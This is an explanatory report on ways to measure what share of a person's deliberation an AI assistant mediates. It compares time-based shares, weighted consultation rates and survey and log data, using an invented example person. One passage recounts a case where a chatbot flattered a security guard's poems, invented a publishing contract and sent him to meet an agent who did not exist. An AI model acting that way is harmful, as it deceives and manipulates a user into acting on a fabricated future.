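# How to measure the share of a person's deliberation that an AI assistant mediates

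## What deliberation is and how an assistant can mediate it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer requests made in ordinary language. People use them to write, to program and to look things up. They also use them to think about what to do, such as whether to take a job, what to wear to a conference or how to answer a message from a partner. Part of their thinking then passes through the assistant. How large a part, for one person over a day or a year, depends on how a researcher measures it. The researcher can count minutes, choices or conversations, or record how far a person's judgment moves after they hear advice. Each method needs a definition of what it measures.

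Deliberation is thinking about what to do. Philosophers discuss it under the heading of practical reason, the capacity for resolving, through reflection, the question of what one is to do (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024, *Practical Reason*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A person who deliberates weighs the considerations for and against each of several actions they have not yet taken and, if all goes well, forms an intention. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning ends with a belief about what one ought to do, with the intention, or with the action itself. A person can believe they ought to do something without intending or doing it, as when someone judges that it is time to get back to work but reads a mystery novel for another hour. For measurement, it is simplest to count settling on an option as the last step of deliberation and to treat carrying it out separately.

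A century earlier, the American philosopher John Dewey analyzed an act of thought in *How We Think* (1910), using a student's account of a trip uptown. The student sees from a clock on 16th Street that it is 12.20, and has an engagement at 124th Street at one. The streetcar took an hour on the way down, so taking it back would make the student twenty minutes late. A subway express might save twenty minutes, if there is a station near. An elevated line runs two blocks away, but its station could be several blocks off, and the subway stops closer to the destination. The student takes the subway and arrives by one. Dewey identified five steps in this account: a felt difficulty, its definition, the suggestion of a solution, reasoning about what the suggestion implies, and further observation that leads to accepting or rejecting it. He added that the first two often fuse.

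Dewey meant his scheme to cover choices as well as puzzles, such as those about flagpoles and soap bubbles. For choices alone, a slightly different set of steps is more useful: noticing that there is a choice, gathering facts, listing options, weighing them, and settling on one. People do not keep to that order (the student goes back and forth between options and facts), and they skip most of the steps for many small choices.

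Aristotle held in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate only about what is in their power. That seems right, and it excludes much of what people ask assistants. Translating a letter is not deliberation, but looking up a train time is if there is an appointment to keep. His claim that people deliberate about means and never about ends, as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, is much more contested. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a long dispute over whether reason can criticise a person's ends or only find ways to reach them. It is better to include ends, because a definition without them would leave out someone wondering whether to want a career in medicine at all, and an adviser could matter a great deal in that case. Aristotle also remarks that people consult others on important questions because they distrust their own judgment. Taking advice is therefore not new,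 but it is an open question how much of it now comes from one kind of adviser.

### How an assistant enters each step

An assistant mediates a step of deliberation when that step passes through it, whether or not the assistant changes the outcome. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) defines intermediaries as go-betweens that convey information or action from one party to another. Some are passive conduits, but Lazar argues that algorithmic intermediaries actively shape the relations they mediate. Lazar is writing about relations between people, but the point also applies to an assistant that gives a person the facts relevant to a choice, because the assistant selects and arranges those facts.

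Suppose Dewey's student had a phone. An assistant with access to the student's calendar could mediate the noticing by sending an alert about the engagement. It could also find the nearest station (facts), name the subway, the elevated line and a taxi (options), or compare their arrival times (weighing). If the student asks which to take and takes it, the assistant has also mediated the settling. An assistant can mediate any of these steps without the others. If someone gets an option from an assistant in the morning and weighs it alone that evening, the assistant has mediated one step but not the other. A tally that marks each choice only as "consulted" or "not consulted" does not record this difference.

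The early steps are the hardest to observe, and they may matter most. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for decisions in organisations, applies an old distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. If a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, managers can keep the right to sign off and still lose much of their control. Some users report this loss of control. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people about AI-assisted work that did and did not feel like their own, and one respondent described their role as "in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". The 64 usable responses came mainly from highly educated, heavy AI users in the researchers' own networks, so they show that the experience occurs but not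 how common it is.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, traces the concern further back, to the point where a future first starts to look realistic. Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over some months, a chatbot praised the poems, then described a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, then named a real meeting place in the guard's town where it said an agent would be waiting. There was no agent and no contract. The guard deliberated and prepared carefully for the appointment, but the chatbot had invented the choice. Ji argues philosophically and provides no measurements, but the case shows an influence that a count of questions asked will miss, because the chatbot could suggest a future as a published poet without the guard asking about it.

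### What consulting looks like among heavy users

The guard's case is extreme. *Beyond Tools*, a small interview study by Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025), is closer to ordinary life. The researchers, most of them at Seoul National University, listed 22 everyday tasks, from choosing a recipe to handling a conflict, and asked people which ones they had done with a large language model, the kind of system behind today's assistants. From 78 responses, they selected the seven people who had used one for at least 13 of the tasks, across intuitive and analytical tasks and for both work and private life. The seven were aged 20 to 39, and five of them used such systems daily. Each gave an interview of about an hour.

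Much of the use participants described was checking. Six of the seven checked their answers with a model before speaking in a class or meeting, to make sure the answers fitted the context. An undergraduate new to academic life asked ChatGPT about conference dress codes, hoping to hear that jeans were fine. A 39-year-old doctoral student, who considered himself weak at reading social situations, asked what to wear to meet a former partner and whether to bring wine or champagne to a party. He liked being asked in return whether the recipient of a gift usually wore gold or silver. Five participants sought help with conflicts and relationships, including one who used ChatGPT to help interpret her boyfriend's text messages and compose replies. Participants preferred it to human advisers for such things because they felt no social pressure or judgment.

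Sometimes participants handed over more than a check. The undergraduate with the jeans let ChatGPT make whole decisions about courses and housing when she could not make up her mind. Others delegated whatever they thought wasn't worth their effort, which varied widely. One student outsourced travel planning but chose his own laptop because he enjoyed electronics. A job seeker worried about being confined to the options the model suggested, and the undergraduate limited which suggestions she would follow because she would bear the responsibility. Despite these misgivings, participants told Kim and colleagues that they expected to maintain or increase their use.

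### Influence, dependence and delegation

These interviews help separate mediation from three things easily confused with it. One is influence, which is a change in what a person thinks or does. If ChatGPT approved of the jeans and the undergraduate wore them, it mediated her weighing without altering her choice, though it may have made her more confident. Kim and colleagues often found people consulting it about choices they already leaned towards. The same undergraduate also asked about an impulse purchase and then did not buy the item. The answer may have influenced her, but she said she already knew the purchase was irrational and needed to hear it from someone else. Without evidence of what she would have done alone, nobody can say how much the answer influenced her.

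Dependence means needing the assistant to function or feel well, and it becomes apparent when the assistant is unavailable. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, reports that one user had a panic attack on waking to find the site down, while other users took outages calmly. Someone who consults an assistant all day can be less dependent on it than someone who uses it for a single thing.

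*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task on the user's behalf. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes it from taking advice, since the system may also plan and carry out actions. For example, asking an assistant which flight to take is consultation, while telling it to book one is delegation. People seem to treat the two differently. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people in the United States and Britain three AI advisers, then asked which, if any, they would use for new, hypothetical tasks. Participants turned down all three 12% of the time when the task was to consult and 38% of the time when it was to act for them.

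Delegation also complicates measurement, because the more of a choice a person hands over, the less that person deliberates. A count of mediated minutes may therefore give hardly any weight to a choice that the assistant made almost entirely, though a count of choices can still include it.

### Numerator, whole and period

Any share needs a numerator (the part counted), a denominator (the whole that contains it), and a time period. The Oregon State University textbook chapter *Measures of Disease Frequency* states that, in an epidemiological proportion, everyone in the numerator must also be in the denominator. The minutes someone spends with an assistant on a translation can therefore count towards a share of waking time, but not towards a share of deliberating time.

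The time period matters just as much. The chapter compares one city with 25 norovirus cases per 1,000 people per month and another with 500 per 10,000 per year. Converted to the second city's units, the first city's rate is 3,000, six times as high. This conversion assumes the month was typical, but norovirus is seasonal, and job offers also vary over the year.

For deliberation there are at least four candidates for the whole:

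- **Waking time** is easy to establish, but most of it involves no deliberation, so even someone who consults an assistant about everything may show a small share.
- **Deliberating time** comes closest to the question. It is also the hardest to observe, because people deliberate in the shower and leave no log.
- **Choices** require a rule for what counts as one, and for whether five conversations about the same job offer count once or five times.
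- **Conversations** are what the companies that run assistants can see. The whole is then the traffic of a service, and it leaves out all the thinking that people do elsewhere.

In the screening survey in *Beyond Tools*, two of the seven participants had used a language model for 18 of the 22 tasks. This fraction doesn't cover a set period, and a person who once asked for a recipe scores the same as one who asks every night. It therefore doesn't measure the fraction of their choices that went through an assistant.

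The share of deliberation that an assistant mediates can tell us about a person's habits, and it may also help show whether the person is becoming isolated from disagreement. Sociologists use the term "high-demand groups" for sects and communes that claim most of a member's time, loyalty and obedience. Rudy and Greil (1981), in *Therapeutic Drug Communities as Social Cocoons*, studied residential programmes for drug users that worked in a comparable way. They singled out encapsulation, which keeps newcomers from sustained contact with people who might contradict the group's outlook and ensures that they spend most of their time with established members. If one assistant mediated most of a person's deliberation, other people might get fewer chances to disagree, and at some share the person's situation might resemble encapsulation. Judging whether it did would also require knowing whom else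 the person talks to.

### Ana's day

We will compare the measures using one day in the life of an invented person, Ana. She is awake for 960 minutes and deliberates for 80 of them. She has four conversations with an assistant for a total of 24 minutes, of which she spends 20 deliberating and 4 on a translation.

Ana faces ten choices, of which one is a job offer and nine are small. Each has a stakes weight, a number that makes a consequential choice count for more than a trivial one. The job offer has a weight of 11 and each small choice a weight of 1. Ana asks both the assistant and her brother about the job. She also asks the assistant about two of the small choices. She asks only a colleague about a third small choice and settles the remaining six without asking anyone.

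Ana rates accepting the job at 40 out of 100 before she consults the assistant. The assistant's advice amounts to a rating of 80, and her final rating is 60. On each of the two small choices she brings to the assistant, she first leans one way but follows the assistant's suggestion instead.

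## Hours of use as a share of waking life

The most obvious way to measure an assistant's part in someone's day is by time share, which is the time the person spends with the assistant divided by a longer period that contains it. Ana spends 24 of her 960 waking minutes with the assistant, so her share of waking time is 24/960, or 2.5%. If the denominator is instead her 80 minutes of deliberation, the four minutes of translation are left out of the numerator, and the share is 20/80, or 25%.

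To get from 2.5% of her waking life to 25% of her deliberation, we need to know what fraction of her time with the assistant is deliberation (20/24) and what fraction of her waking life is deliberation (80/960). Dividing the first fraction by the second gives 10, and ten times 2.5% is 25%. Someone with the same log of use who deliberated for only 40 minutes a day, 20 of them with an assistant, would have a share of 50%.

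We want to measure the share of deliberating time, because people spend most of their waking time on other things. Even if Ana used the assistant for every minute of her deliberation and for the translation, she would be using it for only 8.8% of her waking time.

But nobody records time spent deliberating. Ana can think about the job offer while she washes up, and a diary of her main activities would list only the washing-up. She may also think about the offer on and off all afternoon and be unable to say afterwards when she started or stopped. An assistant's log records the exact times of her messages but not the thinking she did before or after them.

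Researchers could avoid this problem with experience sampling, which means prompting people at random moments to report what they are doing or deciding, but they would need a lot of prompts. Ana deliberates for one waking minute in 12, and with the assistant for one in 48. If she received ten prompts a day for a week, about six would arrive while she was deliberating, and only one or two of those while she was deliberating with the assistant. That is far too few to distinguish a share of 25% from one of 10% or 50%.

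### What browsing histories record

Researchers can log how much people use an assistant. Emily McKinley, a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Davis, and three colleagues collected up to 90 days of Google Chrome history from 499 students at two universities and from 455 members of the public. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes the two studies, which cover more than 14 million website visits. AI sites made up 1% of the students' visits on average and 0.44% of the public's. Most of the students hardly used AI, and a small number accounted for most of the visits to AI sites. McKinley and colleagues classed people as "prolific" users if AI made up more than 4% of their visits.

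These are shares of desktop page visits, which are a poor measure of time spent. Someone comparing hotels can open forty pages in the time another person spends on one long AI conversation, which a browser may log as a single page. The histories also omit phone apps. McKinley and colleagues couldn't see what people were doing on the AI sites, so they couldn't tell work on an essay from a question about a divorce. They found that people tended to go on from AI to sites about education, computers or professional tasks, which suggests that much of the use was for work or study.

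In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) measured use in seconds, with data from Comscore, a company that tracks browsing on the home computers of households that agree to it. The data covered more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Comscore discards visits of less than three seconds and ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, so a tab left open overnight does not count as eight hours of use. ChatGPT's share of browsing time rose from 0.14% in the last quarter of 2023 to 0.40% a year later.

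That average includes households that never used ChatGPT. Only 16.3% had ever opened it on a home computer by the end of 2024. If those households browsed about as much as the rest, they spent roughly 2.5% of their browsing time on it.

Blank and colleagues also tried to infer what people used ChatGPT for from the sites they visited in the half hour around each use. Most use came during what they call productive activity, such as education, job search and looking things up, rather than leisure browsing. This is only a hint about deliberation, because a job search involves many decisions but a maths exercise may involve none.

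The choice of unit can change the result a great deal. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recruited Chrome users in the United States from May 2025 and recorded their browsing with an extension. In a preliminary analysis of 308 participants, they counted sessions, which end after more than 30 minutes of inactivity. Among people who used AI systems at all, sessions that included a visit to one made up about 8% of browsing. But sessions that combined AI with a search engine typically lasted nearly two hours or more, so a single one-minute question could cause a whole evening of browsing to be counted in the 8%. The difference between 0.4% and 8% is not evidence of growth, because the studies differ in whom they include as well as in what they count.

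### Time on phones

All of these studies miss much of what people do on phones. British adults spend an average of four and a half hours a day online, according to *From apps to AI search* (2025), a summary by the communications regulator Ofcom. Smartphones account for 75% of men's time online and 79% of women's, according to the *Online Nations Report 2025* (2026). If AI took 1% of those four and a half hours, it would take 2.7 minutes, or about 0.3% of a 16-hour waking day. But there is no good reason to assume that people spend the same share of their time on AI when using phones as when using computers.

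The best evidence from phone logs is about children. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor their children's phones and tablets. The data covered 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. About a third of the sample, and half of those aged 15 to 17, had used a generative AI app. Users averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about eleven seconds. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day, which would be 18% of a 16-hour waking day. Across the whole sample, AI made up 0.40% of smartphone use.

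An average is therefore a bad guide to any one child, and the recorded minutes are probably too low. They come mainly from keystrokes, so they include time spent typing to a chatbot but not time spent reading its replies. If Ana typed for six of her 24 minutes, a keystroke log might record only a quarter of her use. The data also exclude voice and anything done in a browser. Maheux and colleagues consider their estimates conservative. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it comes from families who pay for monitoring software.

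Estimates based on app use are much higher. According to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, users worldwide spent an average of nearly 20 minutes a day in the ChatGPT phone app in April 2025 (吳, 2025, *ChatGPT行動版App使用時間創新高 每日平均接近20分鐘*). That is about 2% of a waking day, close to Ana's share. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers, reporting that they average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that less than 2% of them chat for over three hours without a break (The Indian Express, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves, and the published accounts do not explain exactly how either company defines a minute of use.

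Use has also grown quickly since the browsing studies. Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people worldwide would spend 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. Some of that growth comes from new users, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also describes existing users returning more often and for more kinds of tasks. The shares from 2024 are therefore probably well below today's.

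### Asking people how much they use it

Surveys are cheaper than logs and can cover every device, but people may not know how often they use AI. McKinley and colleagues asked participants in their general-public sample how often they used AI and compared the replies with their browsing histories. Dolan describes the correlation as moderate. People who reported more use tended to have more AI visits in their histories, but not consistently enough for the replies to replace a log.

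Part of the mismatch may come from comparing all of a person's use with the fraction that one browser recorded, rather than from bad memory. Someone who talks to ChatGPT only on a phone could truthfully report using it every day and have no AI visits in their Chrome history.

*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, looks more encouraging at first. Voncken surveyed 93 people and invited them to donate their exported ChatGPT histories, then compared the answers of 24 respondents who said they had donated with 24 donated histories. Minutes per session and activity on a typical day were similar in the two groups. The respondents reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories contained.

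To protect privacy, though, Voncken did not link people's answers to their own histories. The averages can be similar even when every individual's guess is wrong, if some guess too high and others too low. The thesis is therefore compatible with the moderate correlation that McKinley and colleagues found. A survey might estimate a population's average use reasonably well and still be a poor guide to Ana's time share, and this section is concerned with the individual's share.

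The thesis also shows what kind of use people forget. The share of people who said they typically wrote paragraph-long prompts in the survey was 54 percentage points higher than the share who did so in the histories, where one-line prompts were much more common. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, against two in the survey. People are likely to leave out quick exchanges such as "should I reply tonight or wait?", which also involve deliberation.

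Large collections of donated chat histories could eventually solve the problem of recall. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 65,689 adults in an opt-in US panel shared 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations dated between July 2025 and June 2026. That is about 52 conversations per adult, or one a week if everyone took part for the full year. The published totals sort conversations by subject and hour of the day but do not give minutes per person. Calculating ChatGPT's share of deliberation would also require knowing how long the same people spent deliberating without it.

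### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The advantage of time over more refined measures is that researchers can record it for everyone in an experiment and see what correlates with it. In the largest attempt, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic. Participants talked about whatever they liked, a set personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology).

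Participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than they had agreed to, which is about 0.6% of a 16-hour day. The lightest user averaged 1.01 minutes (about 0.1%) and the heaviest 27.65 minutes (about 2.9%). Even the heaviest user's share was only slightly above Ana's, so the trial provides no evidence about people who spend hours a day with an assistant.

The conditions affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. People free to choose their topic spent 6.02 minutes, compared with 5.12 for those given personal topics and 4.92 for those given impersonal ones.

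At the end of the four weeks, Fang and colleagues used questionnaires to measure loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (roughly, compulsive) use. They estimated how each score varied with daily time spent with the chatbot, adjusting for earlier score, age, gender and condition. A positive coefficient means that people who spent longer scored higher.

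| Outcome after four weeks | Scale | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 0.03 |
| Socializing with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 0.04 |

None of the four associations was plausibly due to chance (p < 0.0001 for each). People who talked longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores.

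We cannot conclude from this study that the extra minutes caused the harms, because Fang and colleagues randomized the kind of conversation and let participants decide how long to chat. Somebody whose closest friend moved away in the second week might talk to the chatbot more and also finish the month lonelier, without either causing the other. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not account for the friend's move. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so those starting scores may already include some of the chatbot's effect. They acknowledge that they cannot establish causation, although in places they write as though longer use reinforced the harms.

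The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so there is no way to tell whether ChatGPT use caused the slight falls in average loneliness and socializing over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could account for both.

Random assignment supports the finding that the voices led people to talk for longer. It cannot isolate the effect of time, because people in the engaging-voice group got a different chatbot as well as more minutes with it. At equal daily time, both voice groups were less dependent than text users (coefficients of −0.11 for the engaging voice and −0.07 for the neutral voice), but these advantages faded among people who used the chatbot for longer. The equal-time comparison may also mislead, because it matches people on minutes that the voice itself helped to determine. A person who talked for six minutes to a plain text chatbot may have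 been keener from the start than one who talked for six minutes to an expressive voice.

The association between daily time and dependence also varied by topic. It was stronger in impersonal conversations than in open-ended ones, which is a little surprising if one expects emotional attachment to grow out of intimate talk. Equal amounts of time in different kinds of conversation are evidently not interchangeable. Fang and colleagues fitted straight lines, which do not show whether outcomes get abruptly worse above some level of use.

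If every participant deliberated for 80 minutes a day, as Ana does, and used the chatbot only to deliberate, it would mediate 6.7% of the average participant's deliberation and 35% of the heaviest user's. These are high estimates, because reflecting on gratitude or discussing the history of technology rarely involves deciding what to do. But they show that 2.9% of a waking day could be a much larger share of a person's deliberation.

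### Three hard cases

For a year, a woman has spent perhaps ten minutes a day wondering whether to leave her husband. One evening she describes the marriage to an assistant, reads its answer and makes up her mind. The exchange takes a minute, which is 0.1% of her waking day and less than 0.03% of the 3,650 minutes she has spent on the question.

The low figure is partly justified, because she did nearly all of the thinking herself and the assistant mediated only the last step. But if the assistant's answer decided the matter for her, a figure of a few hundredths of a percent leaves out the most important thing about its part. Measuring by time counts every minute equally, and people can easily spend longer choosing a hotel than deciding to end a marriage. The log would also look the same if she had already decided and only wanted to hear someone agree.

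Suppose that Ana does an extra hour of translation with the assistant during her working day. The assistant's share of her waking life rises from 2.5% to 8.75%, but its share of her deliberating time stays at 25% because she hasn't deliberated any more or less. A researcher who saw only the log would think that the assistant had become more than three times as important in her life. It may have as a tool, but it mediates no more of her thinking about what to do. Something similar may be true of the teenagers with very long sessions. More than 80% of those who chatted for over three hours had made at least one request related to learning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026). One such request doesn't prove that they were studying, but it is a reason not to assume that they were asking how to live.

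The translation problem is fairly simple to fix, at least in principle. A researcher with permission to read the conversations could sort them and count only the minutes that involve a choice. Solving the marriage problem requires a way to weight choices and to find out what the advice changed, and measuring time can't do either.

The hardest case is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without supervision. Ana spends a minute asking one to plan and book a holiday, then goes to bed. While she sleeps, it spends six hours comparing flights and hotels and pays for them. Counting those six hours instead of her one minute would add 37.5% of a 16-hour waking day to her share, but the agent's hours cannot go in the numerator because she was asleep. Three agents each working for eight hours overnight would bring the figure to 150%, but a share cannot exceed 100%.

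Leaving out the agent's hours produces a stranger result, because a person's share can fall when the assistant takes over a decision it used to help with. Suppose Ana spent ten of her 20 mediated minutes on a choice that she now hands over completely, with an instruction that takes negligible time. Her mediated minutes fall from 20 to 10 and her deliberating minutes from 80 to 70, so her share drops from 25% to 14%.

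A milder version of this may appear in the household data. Blank and colleagues estimate that people who took up ChatGPT spent more time on leisure sites and no less on productive ones, including ChatGPT. Using an economic model, they interpret this as a gain of 76% to 176% in the efficiency of productive online tasks, partly because one question can replace visits to many websites. If that is right, an assistant can take over more of the fact-finding behind a choice while taking less of the person's time. A fall in the share of waking time spent using an assistant could then mean either that someone has gone back to thinking things through alone or that they have stopped thinking them through.

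## The fraction of choices on which people consult an assistant

The consultation rate is the fraction of a person's choices on which they ask the assistant. Ana asks it about the job and two of her nine small choices, so her rate is 3/10, or 30%. Unlike a share measured in minutes, this rate doesn't fall when the assistant does more, because a choice that Ana hands over completely still counts as one choice.

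This rate counts a quick check on a choice a person has nearly settled the same as an hour of discussion, and it doesn't measure whether she acts on the answer. A bigger problem is that it gives a decision about a job offer the same weight as one about lunch.

### Weighting choices by their stakes

To correct for this, a researcher can weight each choice by its stakes, then divide the total weight of the choices on which the person consults the assistant by the total weight of all their choices. If the job offer gets 11 points and each small choice gets 1, Ana's choices for the day total 20 points. The choices on which she consults the assistant make up 13 of those points, so her weighted rate is 65%.

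The job's weight of 11 is arbitrary, though. If the weight is *w*, her rate is (*w* + 2)/(*w* + 9). If she had asked about the same two small choices but not about the job, her rate would be 2/(*w* + 9).

| Weight of the job offer | Rate if she asks about the job | Rate if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 14% |
| 11 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | 94% | 2% |

At a weight of 100, the rate depends almost entirely on whether she asked about the job. It would also vary widely from day to day. If she had no job offer to consider the next day and asked about two of nine small choices, her rate would be 22%. A weighted rate therefore has to be measured over a period long enough to include several important choices, which for most people means months.

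Ana could set the weights herself. Psychologists who study eating have similarly suggested concentrating on the food decisions that bear on a person's own goals. Choosing between salad and pasta is important for someone trying to lose weight and trivial for someone who isn't. But Ana may think everything is important while her brother thinks few things are, which would make their consultation rates hard to compare. Giving each of them the same number of points to divide among their choices would help. It would also be best to ask for the weights before they consult anyone, because a long, serious answer from an assistant could make a choice seem more important than it did before.

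Researchers can set the weights instead. Park and colleagues varied their six hypothetical tasks by how much the outcome bears on the participant's identity and by whether it affects other people. They labelled these stakes without showing participants the labels. A quarrel with someone close is labelled "high" for identity and "low" for effect on others, while screening job applicants is labelled "low" for identity and "high" for effect on others. How much the screening should weigh depends on whether the applicants' interests count. They probably shouldn't count if the aim is to measure how much of Ana's own life goes through the assistant, but they should if the aim is to measure the assistant's influence on everyone.

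Another option is to weight each choice by the harm bad advice could do. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings for chatbot users, includes a survey question on whether people can recall a chatbot informing a decision that would have had meaningful consequences if the chatbot had been wrong. This is a good way to look for danger, but it gives little weight to a choice between two equally good jobs in different countries, even though that choice could change someone's life.

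Some scales would be circular because they would give a choice more weight partly for being the kind on which people should consult someone, and that alone would make the weighted rate high. For example, *35,000 Decisions* (Hoomans, 2015), a blog post for business leaders, sorts decisions into four tiers, the top one for those that call for a leader's own expertise, strategic thinking and consultation with experts.

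### How many choices people make

The denominator is a bigger problem than the weights. Vohs and Luce (2018), in *Judgment and Decision Making*, say that people make a decision when they take one course of action although others were possible. By that definition, someone who walks past a dish of candy has made a decision, and people make hundreds or perhaps thousands of decisions a day. If Ana made 1,000, her three consultations would give a rate of 0.3%.

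A popular estimate is much larger, at about 35,000 decisions a day for the average adult (PBS North Carolina, *How many decisions do we make in one day*). The figure also appears in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, in a scripted chat where the assistant states it as fact and the user wonders about automating some of the smaller decisions.

Hoomans gives the same estimate in the post, crediting it to "various internet sources" and a 2013 book by Sahakian and Labuzetta, and admits the number may sound absurd. Over a 16-hour day it comes to 36 decisions a minute. The only count the post offers in support is a finding that people make 226.7 food decisions a day, which leaves more than 34,700 decisions unaccounted for.

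The food figure does come from a study, published in 2007 by Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* explains the calculation. Wansink and Sobal first asked 154 people how many decisions they made a day about eating and drinking, and the average answer was 14.4. They then asked how many decisions people made about when, what, how much, where and with whom to eat at a typical meal. They multiplied these answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks each person had in a day, and the average total was 226.7. They took the difference, 212.3, to be the number of decisions people made without noticing.

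Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025), in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, reject this interpretation. People give higher total estimates when asked about the parts of something separately than when asked about the whole, which psychologists call the subadditivity effect. The gap between 14.4 and 226.7 could therefore come from how the questions were asked, so it is not evidence of 212 mindless decisions. Cornell University found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals retracted many of his papers, but not the one that reported these figures. Claassen and colleagues object to its method and do not allege fraud.

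They also decline to offer a better number. In *Almudena Claassen*, a podcast interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Claassen uses a sandwich to explain why. Eating one might be a single decision, or a series of decisions about whether to make or buy it, which bread to use, what to put in it and where to eat it. Without a definition of a decision, any total is arbitrary. Claassen recommends that researchers first specify the setting, the unit, the time frame and whose decision it is. The last is easy to forget, because the person who eats the crisps may not be the person who bought them.

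Ana's choices can be split in the same way, which changes her unweighted rate even though she has done nothing differently. If a researcher treats the job offer as six choices (salary, start date, commute and so on) and Ana discussed all six with the assistant, her rate is 8/15, or 53%. If the researcher instead keeps the job offer as one choice and splits each of the six small choices on which she asked nobody into three, those six become 18. Adding the one she took to a colleague and the three she took to the assistant makes 22, so her rate is 3/22, or 14%.

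Weighting choices by their stakes helps here, provided that the parts of a choice share the weight of the whole. If the six parts of the job offer share 11 points, her weighted rate stays at 65%. Weights also limit the effect of trivial choices. Adding 990 moments like the candy dish at a thousandth of a point each would only lower her weighted rate from 65% to 62%. At a tenth of a point each, though, it would fall to 11%, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give trivial choices.

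When measuring a share of deliberation, it makes sense to leave out the candy dish unless Ana stopped to think about it. This rule relies on people noticing that they had a choice, which some do more readily than others. *What Counts as a Choice?* reports five studies in which people in American settings were more likely than people in Indian settings to see the same kinds of behaviour as choices. The Indian participants were more inclined to see a choice when they were responding to someone else. Two people could therefore have identical days, ask an assistant the same questions, and report different consultation rates.

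### What surveys and diaries leave out

Most surveys ask how often people consult an assistant, which avoids having to count their choices. When Park and colleagues put this question to their 121 participants, 45% said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, including ten people (8%) who did so several times a day. Twelve percent never did. By comparison, 87% used chatbots for any purpose at least a few times a week.

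These are frequencies, and the same frequency can correspond to very different rates. Two people who each ask about three choices a week would both tick "a few times a week", but if one makes ten choices a day, that person's rate is 3/70, or 4%, while if the other faces only three choices a week that need any thought, the rate is 100%. The participants were also people who take paid studies online, and they may use chatbots more than most people.

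The survey in *Safety Nudges* asks whether people can recall a specific time when they relied on AI-generated information for decisions about work, education, money, health, parenting, purchases or travel. The answers show how many areas of life AI has touched, but someone who relied on it for one holiday counts the same as someone who relied on it for a hundred. Adding a question about how many decisions people make overall, to turn the list into a rate, would overstate the rate. People would go through their AI use area by area but estimate their total decisions all at once, so the subadditivity effect would inflate the numerator.

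When researchers set the choices themselves, they know how many there were and can calculate the fraction on which people consult an assistant. Park and colleagues' participants declined to consult any AI adviser in 12% of cases, but the tasks were hypothetical and the advisers were already on the screen and free to consult. Participants whose values leaned most strongly in one direction turned down all the advisers 17% of the time, compared with 5% for those with the weakest leanings. The rate of consultation may therefore depend on how many of a person's choices feel open to them.

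*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) asked people to choose between an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest as their guide in each of 30 situations. Participants had to pick one of the five, so their answers can't be used to measure how often they would decide alone. One situation was wanting to know what year the light bulb was invented, which for most people isn't a choice about what to do.

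Diaries record real choices, but researchers studying AI tend to ask only about the times people use it. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten people in their twenties fill in an entry each time they used an AI model over four days. They collected 129 entries, or about three per person per day. Some of those uses involved no decision, and the participants recorded nothing about the decisions they made without AI. Companies that run assistants also miss those decisions when they count requests for advice.

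The diaries show that the numerator is easy to miscount. All ten participants used several models, and some took the answer from one to another for a second opinion. One would paste Claude's answer into ChatGPT to provoke a debate. A count of conversations would record two consultations on what may be a single choice, and a log from ChatGPT alone would omit the personal questions that some participants took to a different model.

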